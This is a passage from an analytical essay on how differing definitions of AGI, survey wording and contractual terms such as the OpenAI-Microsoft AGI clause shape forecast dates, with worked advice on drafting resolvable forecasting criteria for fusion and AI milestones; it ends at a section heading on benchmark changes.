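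*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and combines the results into a percentage. Gary Marcus co-wrote the paper, and its definition is the second standard that Forrester accused him of holding. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The total can hide a serious gap. Few employers would keep a worker who forgot everything overnight, but if the ten areas count equally, a machine with no long-term memory and full marks in the other nine areas scores 90 percent.

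Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay, he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in early 2025 he thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years. His definition requires more skill than the one in OpenAI's charter, so someone with the same expectations about AI progress should forecast an earlier date for the charter's AGI.

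Sarma and colleagues describe several more definitions, two of which are in the last rows of this table.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | A machine that would not count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | humans, at most economically valuable work | a brilliant adviser that needs a person to direct every step |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | the median skilled adult, at a wide range of non-physical tasks | a superb programmer that is poor at most other things |
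| Hendrycks and colleagues' full score | a well-educated adult, in ten areas of thinking | a polymath with no long-term memory |
| "Powerful AI" | Nobel Prize winners, in most relevant fields | a competent all-round office worker |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | the best professionals, at virtually all cognitive tasks | a machine that beats nine lawyers in ten |
| Transformative AI | the agricultural or industrial revolution, by its effect on society | a genius that hardly anyone uses |

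Unlike the other milestones, transformative AI depends on what people do with the machine. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that a forecast could refer to: a capable system exists, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but using a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory around one.

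### Why uneven abilities separate the dates

Toner points out that if machines improved evenly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they would meet all these definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly matter. People began to use the term AGI in the early 2000s to contrast a broad system with programs that only recognised postcodes or caught credit card fraud. Nobody needed to know exactly where the threshold was then, because every machine was far below it.

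Suppose that two forecasters agree on when machines will match people at five kinds of work: writing in 2024, programming in 2026, scientific research in 2029, learning on the job in 2035, and household repairs in 2050. The first defines AGI as matching people at most of the five, so she forecasts it for 2029. The second requires all five, so his forecast is 2050. Their forecasts differ by 21 years even though they expect the same abilities at the same times. A third forecaster who shares these expectations but requires all but the household repairs would say 2035. If they expected all five abilities to arrive between 2028 and 2030, their three AGI dates would differ by at most two years.

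A definition of AGI that requires every ability generally sets the forecast date by the last one to arrive, while a definition that requires only most of them sets it by one near the middle. The wider the spread of abilities, the more this choice matters, and current machines have a very wide spread.

The definitions also combine breadth and level of intelligence, which Musser describes as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but not superhuman. Ben Goertzel, who took up the term AGI when it was unfashionable, expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point". According to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, many people now use AGI to mean a machine well above human level. A forecaster who uses the older meaning will give a much earlier date than one who uses the newer, or will say that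 AGI has already arrived.

### Two milestones and 69 years

The best evidence on how wording affects the dates comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports its 2023 survey, which asked about two milestones. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether employers would adopt it.

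The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, but gave full automation the same chance only by 2116. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, or very soon after it if there is more to an occupation than its tasks.

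| Survey year | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

People usually quote the 13-year move from 2060 to 2047 as a sign of how quickly researchers changed their minds. In the same survey, the choice between "task" and "occupation" changed the forecast by more than five times as much. Sarma and colleagues also report that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the 13-year move is good evidence only because the two surveys asked in much the same way.

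Sarma and colleagues explain the larger gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey's instructions were to ignore adoption. It seems more likely that "every occupation" made respondents picture surgeons, plumbers and judges one at a time and notice how hard each would be to replace, while "every task" made them picture a very capable computer. If so, neither date is much evidence of when the researchers would really expect such a machine. Both dates moved earlier between the two surveys, and that shared direction is more trustworthy than either date.

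The wording can also change after the survey. The summary of the RAND review describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming people at every task, which is close to what Grace and colleagues asked. Later chapters describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, and attach the date of 2047 to that. The second milestone is much easier, because it requires most professions instead of every task and a typical person's standard instead of a better one. A reader who takes 2047 from those chapters will think that AI researchers are more pessimistic than they are. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it.)

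A later survey reportedly gives 2042. If the question and the mix of respondents stayed the same, the forecast has moved another five years, but a difference in how the question was framed could explain the whole change.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a standing panel of AI experts and a separate group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI and 2047 as the median superforecaster's. It uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

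The 2050 date is also conditional. Panellists first gave the chance that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80 percent. The date applies only if that happens. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent.

Someone who gives the condition an 80 percent chance of holding would reach an even chance of AGI only in the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A headline that gave the conditional median, 2050, as the year when experts think AGI is as likely as not would therefore be some years too early. We can't calculate how many without the rest of the distribution.

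The 2023 survey's forecast of 2047 and the panel's forecast of 2050 are each 24 years after the survey that produced them. Sarma and colleagues mention an older finding that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked, much like the joke that fusion is always decades away, though they warn that the finding rests on limited data. Two surveys with different questions and respondents are not enough to establish that the pattern continues, and the 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 38 years ahead, outside that range.

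### A definition with money attached

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made the definition of AGI a commercial question. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the agreement through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft's rights to new technology would end once AGI was reached, so the contract needed a way to decide when that had happened, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for this purpose.

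The 2023 agreement defined AGI by the $100 billion profit threshold. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI needed systems with "the ability to generate" that sum, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. The threshold was based on the cap on investors' returns, not on human abilities. OpenAI therefore could not use AGI to end the arrangement until it had a system capable of generating enough profit to pay those investors in full.

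Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, a summary of the same report, adds that the contract also used the charter's phrase about economically valuable work. But it describes the threshold as systems "generating $100 billion in profits", which leaves out the word "ability". An accountant could check whether a system had earned $100 billion, but judging whether it had the ability to earn that much requires a forecast, and OpenAI could have argued that a system had this ability before it earned anything.

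When the companies added the expert panel in October 2025, the announcement from Microsoft (2025) did not name the panel's members or the criteria they would apply. The October changes also made less depend on the panel's ruling, and under the terms of April 2026 nothing depends on it.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | through 2032, including after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
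| Microsoft's rights to secret research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |
| Selling access to OpenAI's models for other software | only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | through any cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, with a cap, whatever the technology does |

On 27 February 2026, between these two agreements, the companies stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged. Two months later, the new terms from Microsoft and OpenAI mentioned neither, so the definition disappeared before anyone had to apply it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that the clause, the panel and any duty to announce AGI were all gone. The immediate cause was a dispute over cloud computing.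 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, and Microsoft thought this might break their contract.

Greg Brockman confirmed the change that September. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, cited in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

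Microsoft received $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, almost 11 percent of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft doesn't separate the revenue share from what OpenAI pays for cloud computing. Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era" had no effect on the revenue share.

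### The retreat from the word

At the start of 2025, the heads of AI companies spoke confidently about AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away. In April, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave the same estimate as Hassabis, according to Fortune (2025).

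By August, Altman and Schmidt sounded different. Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" because rapid advances had made it harder to define (Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’*, 2025). Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI because the fixation distracted from building useful technology. Fortune also quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, calling AGI "overhyped".

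Altman's reason is good, and Toner makes much the same argument, but the timing allows a less flattering explanation. In the second half of 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, many forecasters moved their dates later because models that had become much better at mathematics and programming were still poor at messier work such as organising an event. When someone drops the word just as early dates begin to look doubtful, listeners can't tell whether he has changed his estimate or abandoned the target. Altman could have removed the doubt by saying what he now expected of the systems he had been confident about in January.

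He later gave a second reason on the Big Technology Podcast, saying of AGI that "we never defined that", as Windows Central reports. This is harder to accept, because OpenAI had defined it in its charter seven years earlier and again in its contract with Microsoft. Neither definition was precise enough to settle an argument, which may be what he meant.

Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* collects the reasons other executives gave. Dario Amodei had "always disliked" the term and used "powerful AI" in 2024, so his case is more a preference than a retreat. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called the term "outdated". Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, compared the talk of AGI to hypnosis. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking" and doubted that anyone would soon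 achieve AGI as Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defined it. He may well have believed that, but Microsoft stood to lose money if OpenAI declared AGI.

Gizmodo's explanation is that language models can't reach AGI and the companies had begun to realise it, but that doesn't fit what happened next. In September 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger model, and Brockman started using the word again, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 23 November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described a safe AGI that truly benefits humanity as the aim of everyone in the industry. Companies did retreat from the term in 2025, but only partially, and some of the people who gave it up have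 found it useful again.

A week after Suleyman's remark, Altman and Brockman published an essay about "superintelligence" and how to limit it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the essay proposes thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a number, and OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on it, but companies would have to test their models on the same text to compare them. There is also no agreed way to translate a lower perplexity into jobs a machine can do, so perplexity couldn't replace AGI in a forecast about work.

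Toner would replace "AGI" with the specific event a forecaster has in mind, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI that adapts to new work as well as people do, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. A company could reach the first milestone years before the third, so a forecaster would have to choose which one to predict.

### How to compare two dates

Different definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. To find out how much two forecasters disagree, a reader can write out both sets of criteria and look for a machine that would meet one but not the other before comparing the dates. This would be a useful check on the AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research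 Institute's panel, whose dates of 2047 and 2050 appear to nearly agree.

Written out in full, the forecasts are less alike:

- In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- In 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, an even chance of it by 2050. AGI meant outdoing the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

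Whether the survey's milestone is strictly harder than the panel's depends on what "human workers" means in the survey's definition. A machine that outperforms 90% of the workers in every desk job, including accounting, law and programming, but can't clean a hotel room would meet only the panel's definition. If "human workers" means ordinary workers, a machine that beats them at every task, including cleaning, but loses to the best tenth of lawyers would meet only the survey's. Neither milestone would then be strictly harder than the other, and the two dates couldn't be ranked. If it means all workers, the survey's milestone would be harder, because any machine that beats everybody at every task also beats the 90th-percentile worker in every desk job.

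On that second reading, the dates can be compared once they are in the same form. The 2023 researchers gave the harder milestone a 50 percent chance by 2047, so they should have given the panel's easier one at least 50 percent by then. The panel, which made its forecast after three more years of rapid progress in AI, gave the easier milestone about 40 percent by 2050. The panel is therefore more cautious than the researchers, and the two groups disagree by more than the three years between their headline dates.

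## Writing criteria that still work at the deadline

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his annual *State of AI Report*, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will mark it. Benaich marks his own predictions, which is rare. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions. Lee contrasts it with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group, of when an "automated coder" will be able to replace the people who write code at an AI laboratory. Even if that date is wrong, readers know what to look for.

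### The drafting procedure

The order of these steps matters, because a writer who starts with the threshold often ends up measuring something nobody needed to know.

1. **Name the decision that the forecast serves.** A physicist choosing an experiment needs to know about gain, while an electricity planner needs to know about delivered power. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would change it. They suggest concrete triggers, such as rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress once AI can complete software projects of several weeks alone.
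2. **Choose something an outsider can observe.** A meter reading qualifies, but "commercially viable" doesn't.
3. **Fix the quantity, threshold, conditions and date.** A fusion gain needs its denominator, and an AI score needs its harness, the software around the model during the test. The two harnesses in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent, so a threshold of 90 percent would have produced both answers.
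4. **Name the resolver and a fallback source.** The resolver shouldn't gain from the verdict.
5. **List borderline cases and rule on them now.** The best ones are events that half the readers would count. In a discussion of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on a site where people bet play money, users argued about a model that solved an earlier year's problems. It might have seen the answers in training, but refusing to count it could mean waiting a year to recognise an ability that already existed.
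6. **Say what happens if the measure disappears or nobody uses it.** The forecast could resolve as "no", become void or pass to another measure.

Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has an unusually complete rule for settling the question at the deadline. If no AI had succeeded and nobody had published a negative result in the last quarter of 2025, the market's creator would settle it at the probability he assigned to an existing AI being able to succeed with four months of one engineer's time. He promised not to bet. Traders knew in advance whose opinion would be used, although an opinion is a poor substitute for a test.

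He also allowed any amount of "scaffolding", meaning extra software to help the model forecast. Settling this condition was important because such software is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to a Metaculus estimate cited in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyant test in Metaculus' guidelines comes from Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped to found decision analysis. A question is clear only if a clairvoyant who can see the future, but won't interpret what she sees, could answer it without asking what its author meant. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, applied the same test to political forecasts.

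"AGI 2027" fails at once because the clairvoyant would have to ask what AGI is. The words "able to" cause a less obvious problem, because she can see a machine pass a test in 2027 but can't see whether it would have passed a test that nobody ran. A criterion about an ability therefore needs to either require a demonstration or include a rule for what happens if nobody attempts one.

A question can be clear and still have little value. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release, and the answer was no. The clairvoyant could easily have answered that question, but the answer depended more on OpenAI's publicity than on what GPT-5 could do.

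### Two checklists for general AI

Two well-known Metaculus questions define general AI with a checklist. Metaculus user Anthony (2020) opened the easier one in January 2020. Its older text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, says that a typical college-educated person could easily complete every item. A single "unified" system must meet all four criteria. It must be able, for example, to explain its answer to a maths problem or report its progress in a game, so a bundle of specialised programs wouldn't qualify.

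| Criterion for "weakly general AI" | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | The prize has closed |
| Score at least 90 percent on a robust Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to | Models may have seen published answers in training |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Outsiders can't inspect the training data |
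| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Developers have little reason to run the test |

The SAT criterion names the years of the exam, so a later redesign can't change the standard. The limit on training material is much harder to apply, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text and may not know how many copies of old exams those collections contain.

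The Loebner criterion relied on a contest for its rules. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had to recover the format from archived web pages, and notes that the last contest, in 2019, used a dramatically different one. The criterion's phrase "of the type" allows a substitute but doesn't specify which features it must share. GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 didn't involve expert judges like the Loebner Prize's, so readers could disagree in good faith about whether it counts.

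Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on the prize itself. The question opened in September 2021, after the contest had closed, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" a month later.

People disagree about which criterion is the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that it is the Turing test, because that is the only item in which people actively try to defeat the machine. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question is still open because of the Atari game, but considers it "resolved in spirit" since 2020. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, claimed that leading models had already met several of the criteria by February 2026. A commenter on another Manifold market about AGI points out that a test's criteria may have been within reach even in a year when nobody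 attempted it.

The harder Metaculus question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the Metaculus criteria, which only some people could meet.

| Criterion for the "first general AI system" | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try to expose the machine | "Well-designed" is up to Metaculus' administrators |
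| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from written instructions | It needs a robot and somebody willing to stage the test |
| Average 90 percent on a question set covering many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each | Errors in a single subject's answer key could block a pass |
| Solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one answer each | Models may have seen published solutions in training |

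Parts of these criteria are well drafted. They require only one successful Turing test or assembly, which avoids the argument over "reliably", and they allow an equivalent model, so the question still works if the Ferrari kit goes out of production.

### What Metaculus changed, and who decides

The most visible amendment to the easier question replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in its name with "weakly general AI system". The definition changed to match, from "an artificial general intelligence" to "AI system". The system must also now be "publicly announced" rather than "publicly known of", which could matter after a leak, although the old text already set the date by a public description such as a paper or press release.

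Metaculus gave the same four tasks a more modest name, which made the headline more accurate without making the test easier. An old "AGI" date and a new "weakly general AI" date therefore refer to the same checklist. The 2013 fusion memo, by contrast, had given a familiar name to an easier measure.

The rules for deciding the outcome are less satisfactory. In the older text, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would settle a dispute by majority vote. That conflicts with Metaculus' current ban on users judging their own questions. A similar committee can resolve the harder question by vote even without a dispute or demonstration. This keeps the question answerable if a test disappears, but forecasters also have to predict what three people will think.

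Both questions can also resolve if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. When reporters asked whether GPT-6 Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, Greg Brockman said "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios. That wouldn't be enough, because he would have had to say that Astra could pass the Turing test, explore the 24 rooms and do everything else on the list. Even then, his statement would be weak evidence, since developers benefit when these questions resolve positively.

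### The dates from July 2025 to October 2026

Metaculus publishes the median forecast for each question, which is the date by which its forecasters collectively give the event a 50 percent chance of happening. The July 2025 figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the later figures come from dated copies of the same page and of Metaculus' question list.

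| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | not shown |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

From July 2025 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved nearly 16 months later, so the expected wait grew. Even in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away, the wait only stays the same. By October 2026, the forecast date had moved almost a year earlier.

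The general retreat from early AGI dates in the second half of 2025 may explain part of the delay. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, describes how opinion then swung back. Andrej Karpathy, a programmer, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. The slip in autumn 2025 fits this explanation, but the longer slip that followed doesn't. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI progressed faster over 18 months than superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had expected.

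Between October 2025 and July 2026, the harder question's date moved eight months earlier, while the easier question's date moved ten months later. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, both dates should have moved later. Different forecasters answering each question could explain some of the difference, but the criteria probably matter too, because only the easier question includes the Atari game and the Loebner standard.

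A median can also move later without anyone changing their mind. In July 2025 the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance to dates up to 28 December 2025. Suppose that a forecaster with exactly those beliefs sees the day pass and accepts that no system has qualified. She must now spread her full 100 percent over the remaining dates, so her new median is the date by which she had previously given a chance of

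0.25 + (0.75 ÷ 2) = 62.5 percent.

The July forecasts reached 50 percent in May 2027 and 75 percent in May 2030. The midpoint between those dates is November 2028, though her actual median would probably be somewhat earlier, because forecasts like this usually give less probability to each later year. The passage of time alone could therefore account for most or all of the slip to August 2028.

In Metaculus' list for 26 October 2026, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell on dates up to 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The rules allow this because the official date is when the public first heard about a system that somebody "subsequently" judges to qualify. Some forecasters may not have updated an old forecast. Others may have expected an existing system, perhaps Astra, to pass later, in which case they were predicting a judge's decision rather than a technical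 advance.

The same list gives a median of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, putting superintelligence before general AI makes little sense if the names describe what people are forecasting. It makes more sense if many of them expect superintelligent AI before anyone gets a robot to build the model Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

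The later dates up to July 2026 are therefore weak evidence that people had lost confidence in AI. They probably resulted more from waiting and awkward criteria. The sharp shift to earlier dates by October looks more like a change of view about AI, because both dates moved and Astra had appeared since July.

### Precise criteria and broad ones

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* deals with the risk that a machine could meet the harder checklist without being AGI. Its author worried about a rigid system that could do everything on the list but couldn't develop new abilities. Traders gave a 76 percent chance that he wouldn't be comfortable calling a system that met the checklist AGI. The market was tiny, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

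Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used a broader criterion, paying out if AI had achieved weak AGI and "industry experts" agreed. One user refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. The rules also didn't specify which experts would decide or how many had to agree. A broad criterion can still be applied when a test becomes obsolete, but people then have to argue at the deadline about what the forecaster should have settled at the start.

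Adding more tests doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that a truly general machine has an 85 percent chance of a documented pass on any one test, since somebody has to run it, and that a narrow machine has a 40 percent chance. If the four results are independent, the chance of passing all four is

- 0.85⁴ = 52 percent for the general machine
- 0.40⁴ = 3 percent for the narrow machine.

The narrow machine almost never passes a checklist of four tests, but the general machine fails it nearly half the time. The general machine would usually pass a single test, but so would many narrow ones. Which error is worse depends on the decision. A safety agency would rather have a false alarm than miss a dangerous system, while an investor about to close a profitable business might prefer to require all four tests.

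### Ladders and clusters

A ladder replaces one threshold with several graded milestones. For fusion, a forecaster could give separate probabilities that by 2035 a plant will have delivered net electricity for an hour, averaged 50 megawatts (MW) for 90 days, and averaged 50 MW for a year. A plant that lasts the year has also done the other two, so each probability can be no higher than the one before it. The forecaster gets credit for partial progress, and nobody has to decide whether one demonstration counts as fusion power.

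Each milestone has to be defined so that meeting it requires meeting all the earlier ones. Scientific gain above 1 would be a bad first milestone here, because an efficient plant could in principle export electricity with a lower gain. The two Metaculus questions also fail this requirement, because a machine could qualify as "general" but not "weakly general" if it built the Ferrari and passed the other three tests without ever playing the Atari game.

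Ladders take more work to write and judge, and a company can announce the lowest rung as though it were the top. The forecaster should decide beforehand which rung the headline will refer to.

A cluster is a set of different questions about one vague idea, none of which has to include the others. For AI that can replace office workers, the questions might cover a test of computer use, the number of people a firm needs for the same output, and customer complaints. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals because any single benchmark can become outdated, often within two years. Metaculus has done some of this for general AI by asking separately about the SAT criterion, in *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*, and the multi-subject test, in *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020).

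A cluster of questions divides forecasters' attention. Those two questions drew 394 and 86 forecasters, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI, and the Loebner medal question drew five. A cluster also has no single answer, so after the deadline promoters and critics can each quote the result that suits them. The forecaster can prevent this by fixing the weight of each question in advance or promising to report every result together.

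### From "fusion power by 2035" to finished criteria

An electricity planner in 2027 has to decide whether to include fusion in her plans for the years after 2035. She needs a plant that can supply power for months at a time. An experimental record wouldn't help her, and neither would a plant that runs for an hour and then needs repairs.

The observable event is electricity passing through a meter. The quantity has to be net, because a plant can send out plenty of power while buying even more. She chooses a threshold of 50 MW averaged over 90 days, or 108,000 megawatt-hours, since that would be big enough to show up in her plans. It is roughly what Helion promised Microsoft and an eighth of what Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects from ARC. Her finished criteria read:

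> By the end of 31 December 2035 (UTC), a fusion plant somewhere in the world will have averaged at least 50 MW of net electricity over 90 consecutive days. Net electricity is all the electricity the plant sends out minus all it draws, across all its connections. The energy must come from fusion or from reactions that fusion neutrons cause in a lithium blanket. Energy from burning fuel or splitting uranium doesn't count. The planning office's outside auditor, who may not hold shares in a fusion company, will decide the result by 30 June 2036 using the grid operator's meter records. If those are unavailable, the auditor will use the national energy regulator's figures or, failing those, readings from a sealed meter that an independent company checks. If no independent record shows that a plant met this target, the answer is no.

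Suppose a plant sends out 60 MW through its main connection and draws 15 MW through another line to run its refrigerators. Its operator might well report 60 MW in a press release. The plant does not meet the criterion, because its net output is 45 MW.

Another plant might send 55 MW net down a private cable to a data centre, so no power reaches the public grid. The ruling is yes if the plant has the sealed meter, because the planner wants to know whether a fusion plant can supply a customer for three months, and who owns the cable doesn't affect that.

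A plant could meet the criterion and still charge ten times the normal price for electricity. If price would change the planner's decision, she needs a more demanding milestone that includes it. Adding "affordable" to the headline wouldn't help, because she would then have to define that word too.

### From "AI will do a software engineer's job by 2028" to finished criteria

A software company might have to decide in 2027 whether to recruit trainees who won't be fully useful until 2029. A public benchmark score would be a poor guide to how well an AI handles the company's messy programs and unclear requests. The best measure is whether an AI does the company's actual work as well as its engineers do, which the company can find out by running a trial.

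> From July to September 2028, the company assigns 800 incoming software tasks at random, half to its engineers and half to an AI system that any customer can buy. Each task would take an engineer between half a day and two weeks. The company fixes the AI's tools, memory and number of attempts before the trial. Reviewers judge the work without knowing who did it. A task succeeds if a reviewer accepts the work and no serious fault appears within 60 days. The AI passes if its success rate is no more than five percentage points below the engineers' and its average cost per task is no higher than theirs. All results must be in by the end of 31 December 2028 (UTC). An outside software auditor rules on the result, and a second auditor, named in advance, takes over if the first withdraws. If the company cancels the trial, the forecast is void.

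The five points are there because of chance. If both groups really succeed 80 percent of the time, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400) = 2.8 percentage points.

Without an allowance, an AI exactly as good as the engineers would fail about half the time by chance. With a five-point allowance, it would pass about 96 percent of the time, while an AI that was ten points worse would pass about 5 percent of the time. The company could reduce the allowance by using more tasks, but the trial would take longer.

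The first borderline case is an AI that asks an engineer for help. If it asks what an unclear request means, the task still counts as automated, because new colleagues ask the same thing. If the engineer tells it how to fix its code, the task counts as failed, even if a reviewer accepts the result. Otherwise the company could call a task automated while an engineer did the difficult part.

Suppose instead that the company dismisses half its engineers in spring 2028 and announces that AI now does their jobs. This doesn't count as a pass, because companies cut staff for many reasons, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming poor sales. The trial would have to go ahead with the remaining engineers.

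The two forecasts have different rules for missing evidence. A power station is unlikely to run for 90 days without leaving an independent record, so the fusion forecast resolves as "no" if nobody can produce one. A capable AI could easily exist without anyone giving it these 800 tasks, so a cancelled trial is not evidence of whether an AI would have passed.

The trial also covers one company and leaves out parts of the job, such as deciding what to build. A forecaster making a claim about software engineers in general needs several trials at different kinds of company, or a narrower headline.

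## Keeping results comparable when a benchmark changes

A forecaster who can't arrange a private trial will usually name a public benchmark, so whoever maintains the benchmark controls part of the criteria. The maintainer may correct wrong answers, add harder tasks or run the tests with different software. Any of these changes can affect whether the forecast is judged correct, even if its wording stays the same.

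METR, a California non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, maintains one of the most quoted measures, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In late 2025 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. Suppose someone had forecast, just before that result, that METR's figure would be above five hours.

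### One model, four measurements

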